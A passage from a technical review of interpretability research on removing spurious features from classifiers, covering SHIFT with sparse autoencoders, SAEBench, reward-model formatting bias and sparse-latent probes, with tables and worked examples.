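Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the same concept labels without forcing its answers through the concepts, a comparison that the test with birds on shuffled backgrounds lacked. This network scored 55.1% on the reversed X-rays, close to the bottleneck's 58.8%, but only 59.1% on the skin images, where the bottleneck scored 70.5%. Most of the gain on X-rays may therefore come from teaching the network medical concepts, and only a little from removing everything else. Removing the rest seems to matter more for skin lesions.

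A hybrid that used the same concepts but added back the full activations scored 30.6% on the reversed X-rays, nearly the same as an ordinary linear layer (30.7%). This suggests that restoring the unnamed features can remove a bottleneck's protection, although the hybrid also used a cruder method to score its concepts. The unnamed features included signs of sex, age and hospital, which people can understand and would reject. Removing these signs explains much of the benefit, whether or not unreadable features generalise badly.

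The paper's main results used concepts from PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than from the textbooks in its title. Averaged over confounded and unconfounded X-rays, classifiers built on the PubMed concepts scored 73.7%, compared with 72.4% for textbook concepts and 72.9% for concepts the language model produced without any documents. No doctor used the models to make a diagnosis. Two medical students rated samples of the concepts as highly relevant to diagnosis, but gave them lower marks for whether a person could check them in an image.

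## Ablating a language model's features by hand

A *sparse autoencoder* splits a network's activations into thousands of features, and people then look at examples to work out what each feature means, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck choose their concepts first. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used this approach to change how a classifier built on a language model generalises. In their method, SHIFT, a person deletes features that they understand and judge irrelevant to the task. Features that the person cannot interpret stay in the model, as does the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to explain.

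### Latents and the error term

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a list of activations for every token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites one such list, x, as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, and its coefficient f, which is never negative, measures how active that direction is for this token. An entry of this kind is called a *latent*. The bias b is the same for every token. The *error term* ε is the real activations minus the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

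In the standard version, training looks for the directions and activations that minimise

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The sparse autoencoder's training loss has two parts. The first keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero for any one token. Neither part depends on whether the latents make sense to people, which can only be checked after training.

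For example, suppose x is (3.1, 1.8) and the bias is zero. One latent has direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and another has direction (0, 1) and activation 2. The reconstruction is (3, 2), so the error term is (0.1, −0.2). Ablating the first latent changes the activations to (0.1, 1.8), where the remaining 0.1 comes from the error term.

Marks and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. They trained an autoencoder for each part of the model, with 64 latents for each of that part's activations. In an earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. They also asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable units and latents were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly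 chosen units. The latents were therefore easier to interpret than the units, but many were still obscure.

### Estimating what a latent does

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of latents at every layer, so SHIFT begins by finding the ones that matter. The effect of ablating a latent is

effect = m(latent set to zero) − m(latent unchanged)

where m is a number computed from the model's output. Here it is the classifier's error, −log of the probability it gives to the right answer. Running the model again for each latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect from the slope of m:

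effect ≈ −f · (slope of m with respect to f)

One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the latents. If a latent has activation 2 and its slope is −0.3, ablating it would raise the error by an estimated 0.6.

The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the latent's current activation and zero. In early layers it tended to be too small, so the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between those two values, which was slower but more accurate. They summed each latent's effects over all the tokens in a text, averaged the sums over texts, and kept the latents whose effect passed a threshold. They call the result a *circuit*. It can also contain error terms, whose effects researchers can estimate in the same way but which they cannot interpret.

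### Male professors and female nurses

The test used *Bias in Bios*, the collection of short biographies used in the FIND experiments. To make the problem as hard as possible, Marks and colleagues trained only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label exactly as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The classifier was a *probe*, a small linear model that took as input Pythia's activations averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Its circuit contained 67 latents. For each latent, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly in a large general collection of text, and looked at which words it made the model more likely to produce. One latent was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it irrelevant. They kept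 another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant and set them to zero.

As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, with the 55 latents still ablated. They repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, where they ablated 43 of 46 latents. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the balanced biographies. The "gender" column gives the percentage of answers that matched the person's gender, so 50 means gender made no overall difference.

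| Method | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
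| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Units chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

The last three rows are oracle comparisons because they use labels that SHIFT does not have. After retraining, SHIFT predicted profession about as well as a probe trained on balanced data. Ablating an equal number of random latents changed almost nothing, so the choice of latents mattered. On Pythia, ablating the latents that people chose worked at least as well as ablating the 55 that a program chose because they contributed most to predicting gender.

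The figures also give a rough estimate of how much the edit reduced accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern. Let A be the accuracy on those biographies and C the accuracy on male nurses and female professors. The profession score is (A + C)/2. An answer matches gender when it is right for the first group or wrong for the second, so the gender score is (A + 100 − C)/2. Adding the two gives A = profession + gender − 50. For the original Pythia probe, A is 99.3% and C is 24.5%. After SHIFT and retraining, they are 95.1% and 91.1%. The edit therefore reduced accuracy by about 4 points on the first group and raised it by about 67 on the second. The edited classifier is more accurate overall once about 6% of biographies break the pattern.

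On Gemma, ablation alone also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and retraining repaired this without making the classifier rely on gender again. Retraining worked less well in the bottleneck study with six students, where the deleted backgrounds returned as "water" and "bamboo". The difference may arise because SHIFT ablates features at many points inside the language model, so less gender information reaches the probe.

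### A list of concepts, and units nobody could read

The concept probe in the table is a small concept bottleneck. The researchers chose 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and used the model's activations for each word as a concept vector. They measured how closely each biography's activations aligned with each of the 20 vectors, then trained a probe on those 20 numbers.

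The concept probe discards nearly everything except the approved concepts, and nobody has to inspect a latent. On Gemma it scored 90.2%, well above SHIFT without retraining. That comparison favours the concept probe, because it learned its weights after the restriction, while SHIFT's probe learned its weights before any features were removed. Against SHIFT with retraining, the concept probe was about 5 points less accurate on Gemma and 10 on Pythia. Deleting the features that people rejected worked better here than keeping only the ones they had listed, although a longer or better list might have narrowed the gap.

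Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to the model's own neurons instead of latents, but gave up because people could interpret almost none of the neurons. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on tokens with capital letters or numbers, and nobody could tell whether it was more related to gender or to profession. Among the units that most affected this task, neurons had an average interpretability rating of 36.0 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for latents.

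The researchers also used a program and the balanced labels to select neurons to delete, as many as the latents they had ablated (55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma). Deleting neurons because they were unreadable would have tested the strong hypothesis directly, but they were not selected on that basis. Deleting them raised accuracy on Pythia much less than SHIFT did, and on Gemma it lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession, so deleting them removed both, as with the unit that responds to cats and cars.

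### What SHIFT leaves in the model

The classifier edited with SHIFT kept the 12 latents that people approved, all the latents that nobody inspected because their estimated effects were too small, and every error term. The features it lost were among the easiest to interpret. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that whatever the autoencoders fail to capture remains uninterpretable after the edit. SHIFT is therefore not evidence that a model generalises better when it consists only of features people understand.

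Their grammar experiments give an idea of what would happen without the error terms. The model had to choose the right form of a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct form agrees with "athlete" and not with "managers". The researchers kept only a circuit C, fixed everything else at its average, and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

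faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference for the correct verb, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Keeping about 100 latents and error terms preserved most of Pythia's performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing the error terms from the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its results, severely disrupted the model, and it could not recover its full performance however many latents the researchers kept. Removing the error terms elsewhere did less damage.

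The earlier version of the paper reports a similar result for ordinary text. Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which removes only that layer's error term. The model's log loss on the next token rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, which means the probability it gave to the correct token typically fell by 21% to 44%. The reconstructions captured 85% to 96% of the variance, so losing even a small remainder can make predictions much worse.

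These experiments are evidence against deleting whatever an autoencoder leaves unexplained, but they are only partial evidence about unreadable features. The unexplained part, called the error term, may mix many features, some of which a better autoencoder might make readable. The grammar test also used new sentences of the same types, so it does not show whether the error terms would help or hurt on data from a different source.

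### A task that a word list can solve

The biographies may also be too easy a test, because most of SHIFT's improvement can be achieved before the model combines any words. Its 55 ablations included ten latents at the *embedding*, the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers without considering the words around it. When critics reran the experiment and ablated only those ten, profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

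An even simpler remedy was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the training biographies. A probe trained on the edited text, using an early layer of Pythia, reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Using the later layer that SHIFT had used, the probe reached only 86.5%. In a different model, a probe trained on the edited biographies using only the embedding reached 92.7%, slightly above one trained on balanced data.

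The critics blame the dataset, not the method. They think any simple dataset of this sort is a bad test, because an autoencoder that only recognised particular words would pass. They would rather test SHIFT on distinctions that no word list can make, such as whether a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, prefers an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with the user.

A word list has its own weakness, because whoever writes it must already know that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended features without knowing in advance what they are. But they had planted the flaw themselves, so their experiment could not establish whether an annotator would have noticed an unexpected one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment was a better test of that, because the 30 volunteers who edited the bottlenecks did not know which concept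 was the flaw.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find unknown flaws in the text itself. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. The method then checks whether removing each pattern changes the classifier's answer. If it does, the method uses that pattern to sort the training texts into groups for retraining. The process runs without human involvement and suits flaws that a short rule can describe, such as the one SHIFT removed from the biographies.

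### Replacing the person with a program

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how good an autoencoder is. They ranked latents by how much each contributed to the probe:

score = (v · P) × (average activation on one class − average activation on the other)

v is the latent's direction and P is the vector of the probe's weights. If v · P is 0.5 and the latent's activation averages 3 in one class and 1 in the other, the score is 1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read texts that activated each high-scoring latent and rated from 0 to 4 how closely that latent related to gender and to each profession.

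After adjusting the instructions, the researchers compared these ratings with their own labels. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge also tended to miss real connections. It was therefore a fairly rough substitute for a person, yet autoencoders' scores with and without it were closely correlated (0.81). Either the judge's mistakes seldom affected the scores, or the earlier ranking had largely determined them.

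This version is closer to the strong hypothesis than SHIFT itself in one respect: the judge was instructed to rate a latent as unrelated to everything if it could find no coherent description of it. The paper says the program ablated influential latents that the judge found unrelated to the intended concept, which would include unreadable ones, much as FIND's votes did. But the paper also describes the judge as a filter for interpretable latents, and it gives no separate results for unreadable ones.

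Better autoencoders made the task easier. In this replication on Pythia, the 16 or so autoencoders from the original experiment brought profession accuracy to 88%. A single newer autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token, brought it to 90%.

On Gemma, the probes in this study relied mostly on profession, so the researchers reversed the test and ablated latents for profession to make the probe better at predicting gender. For professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83% at best, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%. The procedure is the same in both directions, so whether a feature is spurious or useful depends only on what a person decides the classifier is for.

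For a wider comparison, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 autoencoders with an automatic version of SHIFT and seven other measures. They dropped the language-model judge from the SHIFT test. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original SHIFT result on Pythia, before retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

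Larger dictionaries usually had latents that were easier to interpret. The researchers measured this by having a language model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Yet most designs became worse at removing a spurious feature as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The researchers suspect that one broad latent splits into many narrow ones, which would create the kind of redundancy that hampered FIND. Ablating more latents did not solve the problem. Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow latents together, was the exception and generally improved with size on Gemma.

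The benchmark also found that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the SHIFT test measures removal without retraining the probe, whereas the best results in the original experiment came after retraining. *Aligned Training* reports that its training method consistently improves the score for Pythia-160M on this test.

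### Readable features hidden in the error term

The error term can also contain features that people would want to delete. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) observed in *Decoding Dark Matter* that autoencoders trained on general text miss rare concepts, so they trained Pythia's existing autoencoders further on 8 million tokens of text resembling five of the biographies. They compared these specialised autoencoders with the general ones on the same professors and nurses. They also tried dictionaries cut to an eighth of their size, to see what happens when many latents are missing.

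| Autoencoders | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, cut down | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

With the cut-down general dictionary, the classifier still relied on gender after the ablations, even with retraining. The gender information was still in the model, but no one could select it for ablation because the dictionary lacked the latents for it. The specialised autoencoders recovered much of this information, and their latents accounted for some of what had previously been in the error terms. Some of the features in an error term are therefore unreadable only because the dictionary has no latents for them.

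With full-sized dictionaries, retraining reduced the advantage in the worst group from 12.5 points to 0.5. A program ranked the latents by their effect on predicting gender in the balanced data, and the researchers chose how many to ablate by checking profession accuracy on held-out biographies. No person chose individual latents in this study either. The figures for the general autoencoders match exactly those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing latents. If so, part of the 12.5 points could come from the extra labels.

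### Reward models that prefer good formatting

Reward models are a harder and more practical test than biographies. Developers use these models' scores to train chatbots, so flawed scores can affect how a chatbot behaves. Many reward models give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when a plainer answer is more accurate.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried to remove this preference from six reward models. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They scored each latent by how much its activation differed between the two versions and how consistent that difference was across pairs, then ablated the ten highest-scoring latents. The method targets a property that people understand and reject, and a program picked the latents.

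Each comparison in the benchmark pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting in the easy comparisons, both answers have the same formatting in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer has better formatting in the hard ones. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Comparison | Original accuracy | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
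| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points where formatting was misleading and lowered it by 5.1 where formatting was helpful. Among comparisons between answers with unequal formatting, it therefore raises overall accuracy if the wrong answer is the better formatted one more than about 41% of the time. The accuracy gap between the helpful and misleading cases shrank from 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for better formatted answers remained.

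This method replaces the activations with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, so unlike SHIFT, it discards the error term. The small loss on normal comparisons shows that a model can sometimes work without that term. But Sun and colleagues intervened only in the first ten layers, where reconstructions were close to the real activations. In later layers the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, probably because the autoencoders came from the base language model and further training had changed those layers in the reward models.

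A cruder method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly from the activations, reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. The researchers attribute this to the average difference containing information about quality as well as format, so splitting the activations into latents helped here. Choosing latents on one model and ablating them in another was riskier. In one case, this raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on easy ones from 91.9% to 54.2%.

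Automatic descriptions can also mislead a person editing a model. One latent in the examples was active on the double asterisks that mark bold type, but a language model had described it as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". That sounds like something a reward model should value, so someone who relied on the description might have kept the latent.

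Formatting is a surface feature, however, and most of the relevant latents were in layers 1 to 3. A developer could avoid much of the problem by stripping the formatting from both answers before scoring them, as the critics of SHIFT did with pronouns. Sun and colleagues ran a smaller test on politeness, which is harder to strip out. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablation raised it to 66.0%.

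*BiasReducer* (2026) targets sycophancy (favouring answers that agree with the user), length and confidence. Like a sparse autoencoder, it decomposes the difference between a reward model's activations for the preferred and rejected answers into a few active dimensions. But it trains selected dimensions to represent these three attributes, so nobody has to interpret them afterwards.

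## Classifiers restricted to interpretable features

SHIFT deletes the latents that a person rejects and leaves everything else in the language model. A stricter approach is to build the classifier from only a few latents, so nothing else in the activations can affect its output. If features that people can describe generalise better than the rest, this classifier should lose less accuracy on shifted data than an ordinary probe, which uses all the activations.

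Most of the experiments below test that prediction. They come close to testing the strong hypothesis, because the restricted classifier excludes the autoencoder's error term and thousands of latents, many of them obscure. But the latents it keeps are selected using a statistic, and nobody checks beforehand that they make sense. One smaller test removes latents because their descriptions seem irrelevant to the task.

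### Building a probe from a few latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and passed the activations for its last token through a sparse autoencoder. For each latent they computed

difference = |average activation on texts in the class − average activation on other texts|

and kept the k latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128. A latent that averages 4 on one class and 0.5 on the other has a difference of 3.5, so it ranks above one that averages 9 and 8. They then fitted logistic regression to the chosen latents:

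probability of the class = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is a weighted sum of the k activations plus a constant, like the score in a classifier's final layer. The ordinary probe uses the same formula with the model's raw activations in place of the latents.

The researchers scored probes by *AUC*, the chance that a probe gives a random example from the class a higher score than a random example from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If two texts in the class score 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside it score 0.6 and 0.2, the text in the class scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which the probe counts an example as in the class. A probe can therefore keep a high AUC on new data while its accuracy falls because the threshold is wrong for that data.

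### 113 tasks, eight of them shifted

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested whether adding probes built on latents to a set of five ordinary methods improved performance. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation results and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They picked a latent-based probe for 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The probes also brought no average gain when training data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some training labels were wrong.

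Those tests used data from the same source as the training data. For eight of the tasks, the researchers also tested the probes, trained on the original data, on 300 examples from a shifted version of the task. Two of the shifted versions were harder tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three asked whether a text contained a phrase, such as "living room", after translation into another language. In the other three, which concerned historical figures, the researchers altered the spelling of the names or used cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better than the probe restricted to latents.

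### Ranking latents by their descriptions

The restricted probes may have done badly on some shifted tasks because they relied on spurious latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took three of those tasks and kept the eight latents that differed most between the classes. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from examples of what activated it, and another model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then built probes from the top-ranked latent alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

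Cutting from eight latents to one raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for entailment. The appendix reports that this pruning failed on the third task, which was to pick out politicians among historical figures, and the researchers conclude that the probe needed all eight latents. The main text reports an increase of 0.077 on this task, but this is probably a slip for a decrease.

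This is removal for irrelevance, with a language model doing the judging. The judge also had an advantage that a person would often lack, because its instructions told it how the data would shift. For the "living room" task, the results for single latents show how well the descriptions worked:

| o1's rank | Description, shortened | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
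| 2 | Settings, especially indoor ones | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Places and attractions, especially for travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory equipment and experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

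The seventh latent behaved as the strong hypothesis predicts. It worked well in English for no obvious reason and did worse than guessing in French, so o1 was right to rank it low. But the eighth, which seems to have nothing to do with living rooms, had the highest AUC in French. The researchers suspect that its description is wrong or that it detects some quirk of the French test set. The correlation between o1's ranking and the ranking by French AUC is 0.75 for the first seven latents, but including the eighth lowers it to 0.17.

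The descriptions may not have been necessary for the improvement on this task. The latent that o1 ranked first also had the highest AUC in English, so a program that kept the best latent on the original data would have chosen the same one.

### A living room in French

The top-ranked latent is the clearest case of an interpretable, task-relevant feature that still fails on new data. Its AUC was 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

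The fall of 0.35 is about fifteen times the gain from pruning. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason these probes generalise badly, since latents relevant to the task also fail to generalise.

"Mentions of living rooms" is an incomplete description of this latent, so one could argue that nobody had really interpreted it. "The English phrase for a living room" would have predicted the failure, but a person who reads only English examples has no reason to add the word "English". The same problem would affect anyone who approves features by looking at what activates them, as in FIND or SHIFT, because the failure appears in data that their examples don't cover.

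Other descriptions were wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person who trusted that description would have deleted a highly predictive feature.

### Answerable questions and harmful requests

Detecting a phrase is a simple task, and the latents might do better on more abstract concepts. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a model's latents indicate that a question is answerable. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, to find the individual latents that best separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Then they tested those latents on other kinds of question, including equations in which a variable might be undefined and questions about the age of either a real celebrity or a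 person with an unfamiliar name.

On SQuAD, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. Neither approach was reliable on the other sets. Several latents and the ordinary probe did well on the equations. Some latents did fairly well on the celebrities, where the ordinary probe did badly, but the latents did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Adding more latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single latent on the other sets.

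Heindrich and colleagues also found latents in an earlier layer that suited the other sets, but these were not the ones that did best on SQuAD. The dictionary therefore contained useful latents, but there was no way to identify them from the training data. In the French case, the problem was instead that the obvious latent was too narrow.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind chose a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, some of which contained *jailbreaks*, texts designed to make a chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse. The shifted test set used other collections of requests and new jailbreaks. It also included requests that looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to put a harmful sentence into capital letters.

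The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both the original and the shifted data. Probes with five or more latents were also nearly perfect on the original data but did worse after the shift. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team had expected probes with few latents to generalise better, since an ordinary probe has more capacity to pick up minor spurious correlations.

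Part of the loss came from useful information in the error term, which the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out. A probe trained on the full reconstruction of the activations did slightly worse than one trained on the activations themselves. Smith and colleagues could not determine what caused the rest of the loss. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case an ordinary probe succeeds by combining many concepts, or it may have a single concept that the autoencoder failed to find.

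The two sets of negative results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

### Finding flaws in the data

The latents were more useful for finding flaws in the training data. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for telling harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. This also helped the ordinary probe, which would probably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise, so the published comparison understates what the latents contributed.

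Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and chatbot writing. A latent that responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, they could also find this flaw without an autoencoder, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that it too was most active on punctuation.

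A restricted classifier got its best result on their grammar dataset, where the labels were often wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels, and one latent that responded to ungrammatical text also often differed from them. On held-out sentences with wrong labels, a classifier that used only this latent was right more often than one that used 128 latents, which was right more often than the ordinary probe. The simpler classifiers had learned less of the labellers' error. Across all the held-out sentences, though, the three were about equally accurate, so the single-latent classifier must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels.

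### Does a probe test the decomposition?

Smith and colleagues concluded, partly because of their probing results, that they should give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Samuel Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with part of their reasoning. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe on a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments therefore test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether a decomposition is good.

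That is very nearly the strong hypothesis, so if Marks's objection is right, the negative results count against the general idea and not just against one tool. He thought the hypothesis could have been true, but called the conceptual arguments for it "somewhat weak". He would accept a test in which people use their understanding to approve or reject latents, as in SHIFT. The latent-ranking experiment is a small version of such a test, with a language model in place of the person, and it helped on two of three tasks.

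Nanda replied that the size of the gap still mattered. He would have been satisfied if the latents had performed almost as well as the ordinary probe, but a large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. People also want to detect harmful intent, so a tool that does it worse than a simple probe is less useful, whatever the reason.

An experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to this dispute because it used artificial data, so the researchers knew the true concepts. They mixed many concepts into fewer activations and used classifiers to predict whether one particular concept was strongly present. The test data paired concepts that had never appeared together in training.

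An ordinary probe can fail when concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose three concepts share two activations. Concept A has direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (−1, −1), and at most two are present at once, in positive amounts. The training data pair A with B, and B with C, so the first activation is positive exactly when A is present, and a probe can learn that rule. If A then appears with C, in amounts 0.6 and 0.9, the activations are (−0.3, −0.9), and the probe wrongly classifies A as absent. A method that knows the three directions can still recover A, because no other permitted combination produces those activations.

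In the experiment, a method given the true directions was about 97% accurate on the new pairings, however many concepts there were. With up to 500 concepts, a classical method that learned the directions from data was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for an ordinary probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Replacing the part of the autoencoder that assigns activations to latents with a slower, more exact calculation did not help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the directions the autoencoders had learned.

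So a good enough decomposition can make a classifier generalise better, and these probing results depended on the quality of the decomposition. But the method with the true directions is an oracle comparison, and the task favoured it because a single concept determined every label. A label like "harmful" may depend on many concepts. The classifier could also use all the recovered concepts, so the experiment is better evidence for separating features correctly than for discarding most of them.

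*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial data with known features. The best autoencoder detected these features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. This gap reflects a real failure to recover features, as Nanda suspected. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones when a probe used only the best latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, which fits Marks's view.

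### More favourable results

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that latents did better than raw activations on tasks such as detecting toxic messages and jailbreaks. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, then recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Their classifier used every latent in the dictionary, at least 16,000, rather than a few features that a person could check.

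The comparison also gave the latents more information than the ordinary probe, which saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues had measured the effect of this difference on 60 of their datasets. Latents from the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

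Toxicity classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained on English latents again did worse on other languages, scoring 15% to 20% lower in F1 than classifiers trained in those languages. On average across such transfers, using only the 10 to 50 latents that differed most between classes worked better than using all of them, although the best individual results came from the full set. This is some support for restricting a classifier when the data shift, but the latents were selected by a statistic rather than by their meaning.

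For images, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder latents were more accurate out of distribution than classifiers trained on the original activations, except with one older type of network. The researchers speculate that training the autoencoders on ImageNet beforehand made the classes easier to learn. If so, the gain may have little to do with interpretability.

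### What newer autoencoders have changed

Many of these experiments used autoencoders from 2024, and designs have improved since. Researchers have tried to fix *absorption*, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because there is a separate latent for snakes. A probe built on the general latent would miss such cases and do badly on new data that contained many of them.

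Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow latents together, reduce absorption. They are also among the best designs for probes with few latents, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer public collection of autoencoders, uses Matryoshka training (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). But Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka, and found that the newer ones did only slightly better on the original tasks. The trend was not statistically significant.

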